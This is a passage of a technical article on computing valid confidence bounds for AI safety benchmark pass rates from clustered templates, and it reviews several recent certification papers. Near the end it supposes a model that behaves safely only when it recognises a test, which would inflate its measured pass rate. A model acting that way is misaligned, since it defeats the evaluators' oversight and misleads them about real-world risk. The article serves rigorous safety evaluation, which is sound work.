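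If the probabilities are known, an analyst can also use likelihood ratios to reweight the tool's results to match the benchmark's mix of prompts. In the example, the weights are 0.2/0.9 for role-play prompts and 0.8/0.1 for direct prompts. The expected average of the weighted results is again 96%, although the raw pass rate on the new prompts is 82%. The estimate can be very noisy because the few direct prompts each have a weight of 8.

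The probabilities are often unknown, for example when people write the attacks or when a language model generates them and its provider hides its output probabilities. An analyst can try to estimate the weights from past scores. Lee, Xu and Xie (2024), in *Kernel-based Optimally Weighted Conformal Time-Series Prediction*, bound the resulting error in coverage mainly by half the total difference between the estimated and true weights. But they note that the true weights can't be computed in practice, so an analyst can't calculate the bound. The fixed-weight guarantee has the same problem. Adaptive conformal inference still limits the running share of misses, but it has the same weaknesses for pass/fail results as before.

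*Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (2026) estimates a rate instead of constructing a prediction set. It defines an agent's quality as a weighted sum of correct decisions along a path on which later decisions can depend on earlier ones. Its confidence sets use e-values, which are nonnegative statistics whose average is at most 1 when the hypothesis under test is true, so a large e-value is evidence against the hypothesis. The result concerns quality along the path the agent took, so it doesn't automatically extend to untested scenarios.

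To estimate a pass rate that applies beyond the adaptively chosen prompts, a tester can mix in prompts drawn at random from a fixed list, regardless of earlier results, and analyse them separately. The tester can then use the adaptive prompts to search for failures without affecting the estimate, provided that the model carries nothing over from one prompt to the next.

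## Confidence bounds on the pass rate from clustered items

If the templates are independent draws from one supply, an analyst can bound the new-templates rate without a prediction set. A safety claim usually needs only an upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. Clopper-Pearson applied to all 1,000 items gives an upper limit of 5.2% in both arrangements, but it assumes the items are independent, so a valid limit has to count templates instead.

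### One random item from each template

The simplest fix is to pick one of each template's 20 wordings at random, set aside the other 950 items, and apply Clopper-Pearson to the 50 results. Each picked item fails with a probability equal to the average failure rate across the supply of templates, and items from different templates are independent. The number of failures is therefore exactly binomial, however strongly the results within a template are correlated.

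In the concentrated arrangement, the picked items always include two failures, so the limit is 12.1%. Picking loses no information here, because the other 19 wordings only repeat the first. In the spread arrangement, the limit depends on which items happen to be picked.

| Failures among the 50 picked items | Chance | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 5.8% |
| 1 | 27% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 28% | 12.1% |
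| 3 | 19% | 14.8% |
| 4 | 9% | 17.4% |
| 5 or more | 5% | 19.9% or higher |

As with subsampling for prediction sets, the analyst may pick only once. Averaging p-values over many picks removes the luck of a single pick, but the average must then be doubled, which raises the limit for the concentrated arrangement from 12.1% to 13.7%.

### Bounds for template averages

An analyst can use all the wordings by reducing each template to its failure rate x, a number from 0 to 1. The 50 rates are independent, and if the wordings are representative of those the makers could have written, the expected value of these rates is the failure rate across templates. Several bounds on the mean of such numbers hold whatever the shape of their distribution.

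Hoeffding's bound is the easiest to compute. With K templates whose average failure rate is x̄, the upper limit is

x̄ + √(ln(1/α)/(2K)).

For the benchmark, the limit is 4% + 17.3% = 21.3%. Both arrangements get the same limit because the formula uses only the average. The formula allows for the largest possible variance, which occurs when half of the templates fail completely and half never fail.

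Empirical Bernstein bounds estimate the variance from the data instead. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, give a version that goes through the templates in order and has an adjustable setting with a suggested cap of 1/2. With 50 templates, the setting always reaches this cap, and the one-sided limit simplifies to

x̄ + (ln(1/α) + 0.193 × Σ(xₖ − aₖ)²)/(K/2).

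Here aₖ = (1/2 + x₁ + … + xₖ₋₁)/k is a running estimate from the earlier templates. The limit is 16.3% for the spread arrangement and about 18% for the concentrated one, where template rates vary much more.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's main proposal is a bound based on betting. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that the failure rate is m. After K templates, the gambler's wealth is the product of

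1 − c(xₖ − m)/(1 − m)

over all the templates, where c is the share of current wealth that the gambler loses if a template fails on every wording. If the failure rate really is m, each factor averages 1, so the expected wealth stays at one dollar. The chance that it ever reaches 20 dollars is then at most 1 in 20. The analyst can therefore rule out every m for which the wealth reaches 20 dollars, and the upper limit is the point where this begins.

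With c = 3/4 and the concentrated arrangement, the analyst tests m = 15% by multiplying the wealth by 1 + 0.75 × 0.15/0.85 = 1.132 for each of the 48 clean templates and by 1/4 for each of the two bad ones. The final wealth is about 24 dollars, which rules out 15%. For m = 14%, it is about 16 dollars, so 14% remains possible. The exact limit is 14.5%. Betting intervals generally have no closed formula, according to *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023), so a computer has to search for the limit.

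| Method | Spread | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson, 1,000 items as if independent (not valid for new templates) | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Clopper-Pearson, one item per template | 12.1% with two failures, but varies | 12.1% |
| Hoeffding | 21.3% | 21.3% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 16.3% | about 18% |
| Betting, c = 1/2 | 14.6% | 16.0% |
| Betting, c = 3/4 | 11.3% | 14.5% |

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend bets that adapt to the variance seen so far, with c capped at 1/2 or 3/4. With only 50 templates, nearly all their bets would reach the cap, so a constant c comes close to their method. A larger c lowers the limit when no template fails badly, but the gambler loses more if a template fails completely. The analyst has to choose c before seeing the results, or split the starting dollar between several values of c and add up the wealth.

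Methods that use the variance gain more when there are more templates. If the benchmark had 500 templates with failures in the same proportions, Hoeffding's limit would be 9.5%. Betting with c = 1/2 would give about 5.2% for the spread arrangement and 6.7% for the concentrated one. In the concentrated case, Clopper-Pearson on one item per template would give 5.8%.

Betting also lets an evaluator add templates one by one and stop as soon as the limit is low enough, because the 1-in-20 chance covers the whole history of the gambler's wealth. Doing this with Clopper-Pearson would raise the error rate above 5%. This flexibility requires more templates. With c = 3/4, an evaluator needs 78 templates without a failure to show a 95% pass rate, while Clopper-Pearson with a fixed number of templates needs 59.

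The betting bound holds as long as each new template's expected failure rate is the same whatever happened on the earlier ones, which is a weaker condition than full independence. Writing harder templates after seeing the model pass would violate this condition.

If an evaluator draws templates at random from a fixed list, the limit can be slightly lower. For example, when a model passes all 50 templates drawn from a list of 200, the limit is ten bad templates in the list, or 5.0%, compared with 5.8% for an unlimited supply. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas extend the betting method to this kind of sampling, so it also works for templates with partial failures.

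### Templates of different sizes

Picking one item per template and averaging the template rates both give every template equal weight, however many wordings it has. The resulting confidence limit applies to the average rate across templates, which can differ greatly from the rate across items. For example, if one template supplies 960 passes and 40 others supply one failure each, 4% of the items fail but the average template failure rate is 98%.

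An analyst who wants the item-weighted rate can adapt Hoeffding's bound if the benchmark's makers fixed the number of items per template in advance. The margin becomes √(ln(1/α) × Σw²/2), where w is each template's share of the items. With ten templates of 60 wordings and 40 templates of ten, the margin is 24.5 points, the same as for 25 templates of equal size. It would be 17.3 points if all 50 templates were the same size.

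Either way, the number of wordings per template must not depend on how the model did on earlier wordings. For instance, if the makers stop adding wordings to a template after the first failure, hard templates get fewer wordings, which distorts their failure rates.

### Normal intervals and bootstraps

For the concentrated arrangement, the two-sided 95% interval from the clustered standard error runs from 90.6% to 101.4%. The upper end is impossible because a normal curve is a poor approximation with only two bad templates. Cutting the interval off at 100% doesn't improve its coverage. If 4% of all templates are bad, 13% of benchmarks contain none of them, so the clustered standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to exactly 100%. These cases, together with the rare benchmarks that contain seven or more bad templates, reduce coverage to 87%.

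*Can the buck always be passed to the highest level of clustering?*, a simulation study of medical data, uses two common corrections, multiplying the variance by K/(K − 1) and replacing the normal distribution with a t-distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. For the concentrated arrangement, these widen the interval to 90.4–101.6%. When no template fails, the estimated variance is zero, so the corrected interval still has zero width.

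A cluster bootstrap has the same problem, since resampling 50 templates with no failures always gives a pass rate of 100%. Its intervals also cover the true score too rarely when there are few clusters. When Qiu drew 100 maths problems from 50, 20 or 10 templates, a nominal 95% bootstrap interval covered the true score 97%, 93% and 85% of the time. For samples of 40 programming tasks from eight, four or two code repositories, coverage was 91%, 82% and 53%. With one repository it was 0%, because every resample contains that same repository.

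### Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova's simulations

Confidence intervals based on the normal approximation can fail even when items are independent. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested these intervals on simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They drew 100 true pass rates evenly from 0 to 100%. For each rate, they simulated 200 datasets of each size, or 80,000 in total. They computed intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%, and repeated the experiment five times.

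With 100 independent questions, the 95% normal interval covered the true rate 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short. Wilson intervals, a standard alternative for proportions, and Bayesian intervals came close to their nominal levels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found a similar pattern in simulations with 15 to 100 pass/fail items. Bootstrap intervals covered the true rate 82.5% of the time on average, and Wilson intervals covered it 95.3% of the time. In the worst setting, coverage was 16.6% for the bootstrap and 90.8% for Wilson.

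Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson over Clopper-Pearson, which they consider too wide, but the extra width can be useful for a safety limit. If a model passes all 50 templates, the one-sided 95% Wilson upper limit on its failure rate is 5.1%. A model with a true failure rate of 5.2% has about a 7% chance of passing all 50, so the limit falls below the true rate more often than the permitted 5%. Clopper-Pearson keeps the chance of this error at or below 5% for every true rate.

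For clustered questions, Bowyer and colleagues drew each cluster's pass rate from a beta distribution around the overall rate, with a parameter d controlling how much the clusters differed. The intraclass correlation is then 1/(1 + d), and their choice of d makes it about 0.6 on average, similar to the 0.54 implied by Miller's results on DROP. Both the ordinary and the clustered normal intervals had too little coverage in small samples. Only a Bayesian interval based on the clustered model had the right coverage at every sample size. They plotted these results without giving coverage figures, but the 87% coverage for 50 all-or-nothing templates shows how far a clustered normal interval can fall short.

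### Methods from survey statistics

Survey statisticians had faced the problem of computing confidence intervals from such clustered data for decades, because household surveys sample people in clusters and often measure rare conditions. In *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*, Graubard and Korn (1998) adapted the binomial interval to survey data. In their limited simulations, the adapted interval had better coverage than the normal interval and two other alternatives. Bowyer and colleagues later wrote that they knew of "no readily available frequentist methods" for such data, meaning methods designed for coverage over repetitions.

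Their method divides the number of items by the estimated design effect, reduces the result slightly to allow for the small number of clusters, and applies Clopper-Pearson to this effective sample size. In the concentrated arrangement, the effective sample size is about 47 and the upper limit is about 12.4%, close to the 12.1% obtained using one item per template.

Standard software has offered such intervals for years. The *svyciprop* function in R's survey package computes them, and SAS's SURVEYFREQ procedure offers several alternatives to the normal interval. Since the 2017 edition of *Health, United States*, the US National Center for Health Statistics has used Graubard and Korn's version to decide which percentages are reliable enough to publish. In biomedicine, *A Comparison of Some Approximate Confidence Intervals for a Single Proportion* proposes two more intervals for clustered yes/no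 data, one based on Wilson's.

The normal interval is still common in surveys too. Franco, Little and colleagues (2018) say in *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys* that the largest US household survey uses it, although its coverage is often poor for small proportions and it can extend below zero. They compared it with seven alternatives in simulations.

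So Bowyer and colleagues' remark was wrong, although tools for AI evaluation had not adopted these methods. Chandrahas's 2026 library still offers Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals only for independent items and uses a bootstrap for clusters. An exact method was also already available, since one can pick one item per cluster and run the Clopper-Pearson function in Bowyer and colleagues' example code.

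Graubard and Korn's interval is approximate because it relies on an estimated design effect. In the spread arrangement, the estimate is below 1. If the analyst caps the effective sample size at 1,000, the upper limit is about 5.2%, the same as for independent items. This limit can be too low. If 3% of all possible templates fail completely and the rest fail on 4% of their wordings, the true failure rate is 6.9%, but a benchmark of 50 templates has a 22% chance of containing no completely bad template. Such a benchmark would look much like the spread arrangement and give a limit near 5.2%. The distribution-free limits of 11% or more allow for this possibility.

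The interval is least reliable when the model passes every item, because the results then have no variation from which to estimate a design effect. Some software then uses the actual number of items, which gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate for 1,000 items. An analyst should use the number of templates instead, which gives a limit of 5.8%.

### Bayesian and mixed models

A model of how templates differ can give a lower limit on the pass rate. Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method starts from a uniform prior for the overall pass rate and an exponential prior for d. It draws 10,000 pairs from these priors, weights each pair by how probable it makes the observed number of passes in each cluster, and computes the interval from the weighted values. The computation took about a fifth of a second in the largest case.

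For the concentrated arrangement, this model gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of about 10%, compared with 12.1% from Clopper-Pearson. If all 1,000 items pass, the model's limit is about 3.4%, compared with 5.8% from Clopper-Pearson. No method can give an upper limit below 5.8% after 50 clean templates and still guarantee 95% coverage for every possible supply of templates. If slightly fewer than 5.8% of templates always fail, a benchmark of 50 templates will include none of them slightly more than 5% of the time, and an upper limit below the true failure rate would be wrong in all those cases.

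The Bayesian limit is lower because the prior for d makes it unlikely that the wordings of a template all pass or all fail. If every template does behave that way and 4% of templates are bad, the 3.4% limit is too low for the 13% of benchmarks that happen to contain no bad templates. Bowyer and colleagues' tests would not have revealed this because they drew d from the distribution that their Bayesian model assumes, even in the runs that fixed the true pass rate at 50%, 80% or 95%.

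Generalized linear mixed models, which NIST found gave the narrowest intervals, make similar assumptions, typically that the templates' difficulties follow a normal distribution on the log-odds scale. NIST notes that these models also offer some ways to check their assumptions. The concentrated arrangement would fail such a check because every template either passes or fails completely, which makes the best-fitting variance between templates infinite.

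An analyst could report both a model-based limit and a distribution-free one. If the two lead to different decisions, the decision depends on an assumption about unseen templates.

### How many templates a claim needs

If a model passes all 1,000 items, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 0.3% when the items are independent, but 5.8% when they come from 50 templates. To show a pass rate of at least p with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs K independent templates with no failures, where K is large enough that p^K is at most 5%. The table gives the required K when one item is used from each template.

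| Pass rate to show with 95% confidence | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

Existing benchmarks can support only modest claims by this standard. A perfect score on BioDisclose's 24 scenarios would bound the failure rate at 11.7%. If their items are independent, the bound would be 2.7% for AgentHarm's 110 tasks and 0.7% for SORRY-Bench's 440 requests. To show a 99.9% pass rate without further assumptions, benchmark makers would have to invent about 3,000 scenarios.

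When failures are common enough for a standard error to be useful, a pilot study can help choose the mix of templates and wordings. Qiu gives the example of a team that can use only 100 maths problems and wants the score's standard deviation to be at most 4 points. Using pilot estimates, Qiu predicted a standard deviation of 3.9 points for 50 templates with two problems each and 6.4 for 20 templates with five each. The actual figures were 3.9 and 6.5, so only the 50-template design meets the limit. Going from five to ten problems per template would lower the standard deviation by only about 2%.

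Qiu recommends a pilot with at least 15 separate source questions. With 15 to 24, most predictions of how much clustering would increase the standard deviation were between 12% too low and 16% too high. With six source questions, predictions could be 38% too low. The pilot took 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 for the evaluation, so it is worthwhile only if the team reuses the estimates or already has results from earlier systems.

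The correction worked less well for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. The widened intervals, nominally 95%, covered the true score only 85% of the time with 20 templates and 76% with 10. Safety tests use the same kind of score when they count a prompt as a failure if any of several attempts gets a harmful answer.

### Checking coverage by simulation

An analyst can test any of these methods on simulated benchmarks whose true failure rate is known.

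1. Set the numbers of templates and wordings to match the benchmark, and choose a true failure rate q and an intraclass correlation r.
2. Draw a failure rate for each template from a beta distribution with parameters qd and (1 − q)d, where d = (1 − r)/r. For q = 4% and r = 0.3, the parameters are about 0.093 and 2.24. As a harder test, make each template fail completely with probability q and otherwise never fail.
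3. Draw the wordings' results and compute the upper limit exactly as in the real analysis, including any special rule for benchmarks with no failures.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and record how often the limit is at or above q.
5. Try other values of q and r, especially failure rates close to the limit in the planned claim, and report the lowest coverage.

Averaging over many failure rates, as Bowyer and colleagues did in their main experiments, can hide poor coverage at the low rates that matter for safety. Coverage estimates are also more precise with more simulated trials. Chandrahas checked bootstrap intervals with 200 trials, which leaves a standard error of about 1.5 points on a coverage of 95%, compared with 0.2 points for 10,000 trials.

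Coverage can be calculated exactly for all-or-nothing templates. The table shows how often one-sided 95% limits from 50 such templates are at or above the true failure rate.

| Method | True failure rate 4% | True failure rate 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson, 1,000 items as if independent | 60% | 58% |
| Clustered normal limit | 87% | 81% |
| Clopper-Pearson, one item per template | 100% | 95.5% |
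| Hoeffding | 100% | 100% |
| Betting, c = 3/4 | 100% | 100% |

A second check uses real results instead of a simulated distribution. With a large pool of templates, the analyst can repeatedly draw a small set, compute the limit from it, and compare that limit with the failure rate of the whole pool. The pool must be much larger than each set. In Qiu's test, ordinary intervals covered the true score 99% of the time when every problem had its own template, partly because each draw included a large share of the available templates.

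A fair test compares the failure rate on one half of the templates with a prediction bound computed from the other half. The confidence limit is too tight for this comparison because the held-out half is a future batch.

With only 50 templates, the analyst can still drop one at a time and recompute the limit. In the concentrated arrangement, dropping one bad template lowers the observed failure rate from 4% to 2% and the Clopper-Pearson limit from 12.1% to 9.3%. In the spread arrangement, dropping any single template changes the observed failure rate by less than 0.1 percentage points.

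## Checking a published coverage claim

An analyst with the data can test a method by simulation, but a reader often has only a published claim, such as "at least 94.8% safe with 95% confidence". An evaluator could arrive at that claim by applying Clopper-Pearson to the 960 passes on the 1,000-prompt benchmark. A reader can judge how much of such a claim the data support by asking six questions in order.

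1. Which pass rate does the interval contain? It could be the rate on the fixed items, on new wordings, on new templates or in real use. If the claim doesn't specify one, a reader should assume the narrowest.
2. What did the evaluators draw at random? Random draws from a list justify a claim about that list. If people invented the scenarios, a claim about new scenarios rests on an assumption about how they came up with them.
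3. What is the independent unit? With the 50 templates as units, the 94.8% falls to 87.9% in the concentrated arrangement.
4. Did the evaluators fix the method, its levels and the sample size before seeing any results? Mouzouni's reliability level fails this test. So does redrawing one wording per template until the result looks good. In the spread arrangement, ten redraws give a 75% chance of at least one draw with no failures, which would produce a lower limit of 94.2%.
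5. Does the guarantee hold for most benchmarks, or only on average over them? A claim with both a rate and a confidence level should be true for that share of benchmarks. A claim of "95% coverage" alone usually refers to an average.
6. Who graded the responses, and how often is that grader wrong?

Five recent papers offer guarantees of this general kind, but for very different rates.

### A bound for one prompt

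*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that a model gives a harmful response to one fixed prompt. Only the model's response is random, so repeated responses are independent and Clopper-Pearson applies. The bound covers only that prompt, at particular settings, with responses of up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words).

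If no sampled response is harmful, the Clopper-Pearson lower limit on the probability of harm is zero. Nazeri and colleagues therefore add a lower bound that doesn't depend on sampling. A model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token, so its possible responses form a tree. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities along its branch. The method searches part of the tree and adds up the probabilities of branches where the partial response is already harmful. The true probability of harm is certain to be at least this total, because finding more harmful branches could only increase the total.

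To find harmful branches quickly, the researchers compare the model's internal activity on 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses, then favour branches that resemble the harmful ones. If this guide works badly, the bound is still valid but may be close to zero.

The experiment covered four prompts at ten combinations of settings each, with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens per method. None of the sampled responses in these 40 cases was harmful.

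| Request | Model | 95% upper limits from sampling | Highest lower bound from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives, for a stated peaceful purpose | Phi-4 | 24.7–28.4% | 3 in 100 trillion |
| Explosives, for a weapon | Llama 3.2 3B | 3.8–5.2% | 6 in 10 million |
| Hacking a neighbour's network | Llama 3.2 3B | 9.2–9.4% | 4 in 100 million |
| Robbing a bank | Llama 3.2 3B | 8.6–11.9% | 1.3 in a million |

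The upper limits are high because 1,000 tokens allow only a few responses, between 11 and about 95 by the Clopper-Pearson formula. Even in the most informative case, the upper limit is about 75,000 times the lower bound.

The lower bound was above zero in 38 of the 40 cases, which disproves any claim that the model never gives a harmful response to those prompts. Nazeri and colleagues conclude that the model "cannot be certified for safety", but that depends on the standard. A failure probability of one in a million is above zero but would meet a requirement of 99.9% safe responses.

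For three of the four prompts, a response counted as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms. Some of the flagged responses began with a warning that the activity was illegal, and a refusal that mentioned a listed term would also count. The lower bound is therefore exact for matches to the word list, but not necessarily for harm. Nazeri and colleagues note that the tree can become very large, and they plan to extend the method from single prompts to distributions of prompts.

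### A bound for prompts that a program generates

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers a whole range of prompts, which evaluators define in a short program. The program contains a graph whose nodes are concepts or questions and whose edges connect related ones. It makes each prompt by inserting a randomly drawn part of the graph into a text template.

In a test of long conversations, for example, the nodes are harmful questions, and a random path through the graph sets the questions and their order. A conversation fails if any of the model's replies is harmful. Replies within a conversation depend on one another, but the paths are drawn independently, so Clopper-Pearson applies with conversations as the units.

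When a program samples test items at random, the items are independent by design, so there is no need to assume that invented scenarios behave like random draws. But the bound covers only what the program can generate. Suppose a program chose one of the benchmark's 50 templates and one of its wordings at random 1,000 times, and the model passed 960 times. The 94.8% lower limit would then be valid for those templates and wordings, but not for a new template.

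The main results in *Lumos* are lower bounds on failure. The vision-language model Qwen-VL gave unsafe responses at least 90% of the time in driving scenarios with a right turn in the rain. With 95% confidence, Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information on prompts from an adversarial distribution. For the email test, the researchers used a tool that bounds the chance of a leak over all the model's possible answers to each prompt, so the result doesn't rely on one sampled answer.

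These results are strong evidence of a problem, but the 24% doesn't apply to ordinary users, who send different prompts. Chaudhary and colleagues argue that statistical bounds are the strongest guarantees available for deployed models, because isolated failures are inevitable among so many possible inputs.

### A certification threshold from aviation

Regulations such as the EU AI Act require evidence that high-risk systems are safe, but they don't set a maximum failure rate. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that regulators publicly set a maximum and the range of inputs it applies to. Developers would then have to show that their system's failure rate is below that maximum. As an example, they apply aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours to a car's automatic braking system.

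The test uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA starts from one image that the network classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies, for instance with added glare. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses that distribution to estimate how often an altered copy would cause an error. gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of images, averages the estimates and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

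The bound therefore applies to altered versions of images that the network gets right. It does not cover cases where the network misses a pedestrian in an ordinary image. It also requires the images to be independent, and consecutive frames from one drive are not.

The aviation threshold is far beyond what this method can show. At 99% confidence, a Hoeffding margin of one in a billion requires about 2.3 × 10^18 images, which would take about 73,000 years to process at a million images per second. The threshold is also a rate per hour, while gRoMA estimates a rate per altered image, and a camera takes many images in an hour.

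Hoeffding's margin covers the choice of images but not errors in RoMA's estimate for each one. A probability of one in a billion is about six standard deviations out on the normal curve, too far for a few thousand copies to show whether the curve still fits. Levy and Perl cite a test on language models with random typing errors, in which RoMA estimated robustness at 94.44% and 93.94%, against true values of 94.61% and 93.84%. These estimates are close, but the larger error is 1.7 million times the aviation threshold, and the second estimate was too high.

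Levy and Perl acknowledge that the guarantee fails if the scores aren't normally distributed, and in the typing-error test they often weren't. One of their remedies is to narrow the range of inputs until the scores look normal and list the excluded inputs as uncertified. This weakens the rule that regulators fix the range in advance, because the developer's test results then determine which inputs the certificate covers. Levy and Perl also exclude deliberate attacks and say that industry has not yet adopted the tools. Their braking example is a proof of concept with no measured failure rate, and they leave testing on a deployed system to future work.

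### Bounds on the judge's errors

A model's measured pass rate also depends on its grader. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) bounds the share of responses that a judge model labels incorrectly. Safety labels are scarce, so the paper uses the same labelled responses to train the judge and to compute the bound, instead of the simplest method, which is to test the judge on labelled responses held out from training.

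A judge could memorize its training data, so the bound includes a penalty for complexity. The researchers start with an existing safety judge, such as Llama Guard, train a small set of adjustments and compress them. Fewer bits in the compressed adjustments mean a smaller penalty. Let e be the judge's error rate on n training examples and b the number of bits, including a few extra to mark the length. With 95% confidence, the true error rate E satisfies

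e × ln(e/E) + (1 − e) × ln((1 − e)/(1 − E)) ≤ (b × ln 2 + ln((2 + √(2n))/0.05))/n.

The upper limit is the largest E that meets this condition. In one example from the paper, the adjustments to an eight-billion-parameter judge take 576 bits if each layer has its own scaling factor and 80 bits if all layers share one. If the judge mislabels 10% of 10,000 training examples, the limit on its true error rate is 20.8% with 576 bits and 14.0% with 80. If it had made the same number of errors on 10,000 new examples, Clopper-Pearson would give a limit of 10.5%.

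Lamb and colleagues tested five judge models on four benchmarks with two measures of error. The shared scaling factor gave the tightest bound in all 40 combinations. The bound holds for every possible judge at once, so an evaluator can choose a judge after seeing the data, as long as the description includes the choice. Choosing among eight configurations adds three bits to that description.

The guarantee requires independent examples with known correct labels, so examples that are different wordings of the same template would violate the independence requirement. It also requires the model under test, its settings, its system prompt and the mix of prompts to stay the same after certification. Lamb and colleagues say changes to this distribution require a new calculation.

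Adding a judge's error rate to a bound on the judged failure rate gives a bound on the true failure rate, because the two failure rates can't differ by more than the share of wrong labels. In the concentrated arrangement, the upper limit on the judged failure rate is 12.1%. If the 14.0% upper limit on the judge's error rate applied to the same source of prompts, the true failure rate would be at most 26.1%, with 90% confidence because each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong.

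*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) uses a guardrail model to detect unsafe passages while another model is writing, and then has that model rewrite them. The risk that the paper bounds is defined for each response as one minus the same guardrail's score for "safe". A harmful response that the guardrail doesn't recognize therefore gets past the filter and also counts as low-risk in the bound.

Kang and colleagues state their theorem as a limit on the risk for a given prompt, but the formula uses only the average risk over the calibration prompts. If half of all prompts had a risk of 20% and the rest had none, the formula would give a limit slightly above 10% with enough data, and the risk for half of the prompts would exceed that limit.

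### Errors that sampling intervals leave out

A sampling interval reflects how much results vary between random draws. It doesn't account for anything that shifts all the draws in the same direction, and collecting more items doesn't remove that shift.

Training on the test items is one such error. Suppose the developer trained the model on 30 of the benchmark's 50 templates, and both bad templates are among the other 20. The model then fails 10% of the templates it hasn't seen, and the 95% upper limit from those 20 is 28.3%, compared with 12.1% from all 50. Secret test items reduce this risk. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, a new NIST program that is starting with vision-language models keeps its test data from models until they are tested.

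Hand-picking test items can raise or lower the pass rate. If benchmark makers keep only the scenarios that earlier models failed, a new model will look worse than it would on typical scenarios. Makers who prefer scenarios that are easy to grade may leave out subtle failures. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in *Best Practice* (2026) that automated grading encourages evaluators to measure what a machine can easily score.

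Wording can also have a large effect. Levy and Perl cite a study in which leading models switched between refusing harmful requests and complying with them 5% to 20% of the time after small changes in format. If 5% of the benchmark's results switched, its pass rate could be anywhere from 91% to 99%. If 20% switched, it would be between 76% and 84%, because at most 40 of the 200 changes could be from fail to pass. An interval includes this variation only if the evaluators drew wordings and formats at random.

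A biased judge can miss failures in every template. If it misses a third of harmful responses and never flags a safe one, and it found 40 failures, there were actually 60, a failure rate of 6%. To find the other 20, people have to check responses that the judge passed. A random sample of 100 of the 960 passes has about an 11% chance of including none of them.

Some models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. If a model recognizes 80% of the benchmark's prompts as tests and always handles those safely, a 4% failure rate on the benchmark means a 20% failure rate on the prompts it doesn't recognize. A larger benchmark of the same kind would only measure the 4% more precisely. Grading a random sample of real conversations could reveal the higher failure rate.

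Finally, users can search for failures. If 4% of scenarios are bad, someone who tries 20 at random has a 56% chance of finding at least one, and can then reuse or share it. Even very rare failures matter if users can easily make many attempts. For the bank robbery prompt, the highest lower bound from Nazeri and colleagues implies a 74% or greater chance of getting at least one harmful response in a million attempts.

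Stanford AIMS Lab's *BenchRisk* covers a broader set of problems, listing 57 ways a benchmark can fail and 196 ways to reduce the risks. It rates the reliability of 26 benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores range from 0.115 to 0.706, with a median of about 0.36. They can help a reader compare benchmarks, but they can't be used to calculate how much to widen a confidence interval.

### What current guidance asks for

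On January 30, 2026, NIST released draft voluntary guidance, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2). According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results. The comment period ended on March 31, but NIST's list of updates still included no final version in early December.

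According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), NIST recommends a statistical analysis of uncertainty that separates variation due to randomness in the model's answers from variation due to the choice of test items. NIST warns that this analysis may leave out other factors, such as prompt format, and suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each item as well as totals, release transcripts and qualify their claims.

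Item-level results are especially useful for a benchmark made from templates. The spread and concentrated arrangements have identical totals, but a reader with each item's result and template number could tell them apart and compute a valid limit. The evaluators would still have to say whether they mean the interval to cover new wordings or new templates.

The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further and recommend running each task several times, reporting how much the results vary, and describing the worst outcomes and the severity of failures. They used five runs per task in their own study of 14 models. Repeated runs can show whether an agent always fails the same tasks, which a developer might be able to fix, or fails unpredictably.

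The International Network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published its guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026. The guidance builds on NIST's draft and recommends stating the purpose of an evaluation in advance, using varied test items and checking automated grades against human judgements on a representative sample. But it mainly covers what models can do. It excludes tests of whether models refuse harmful requests or tend to behave in certain ways, and it doesn't cover how to interpret results. Someone reporting a safety pass rate can use its advice on grading but needs another source for how to calculate the interval.

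### Reporting the 1,000-prompt benchmark

Suppose the evaluators decided before testing to pick one wording at random from each template and apply Clopper-Pearson. In the spread arrangement, they would need to report how many of the 50 picked items failed, because the limit depends on it. For the concentrated arrangement, they could write:

> The model passed 960 of 1,000 prompts (96%), and all 40 failures came from two of the 50 scenarios. If these scenarios are independent draws from those we could have written, and the grades are correct, the model's average pass rate across such scenarios is at least 87.9% with 95% confidence. This is a one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit, calculated from one random wording per scenario, as planned before testing. It assumes that the model did not train on these prompts and behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. It does not apply to real users'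 requests or deliberate attacks.
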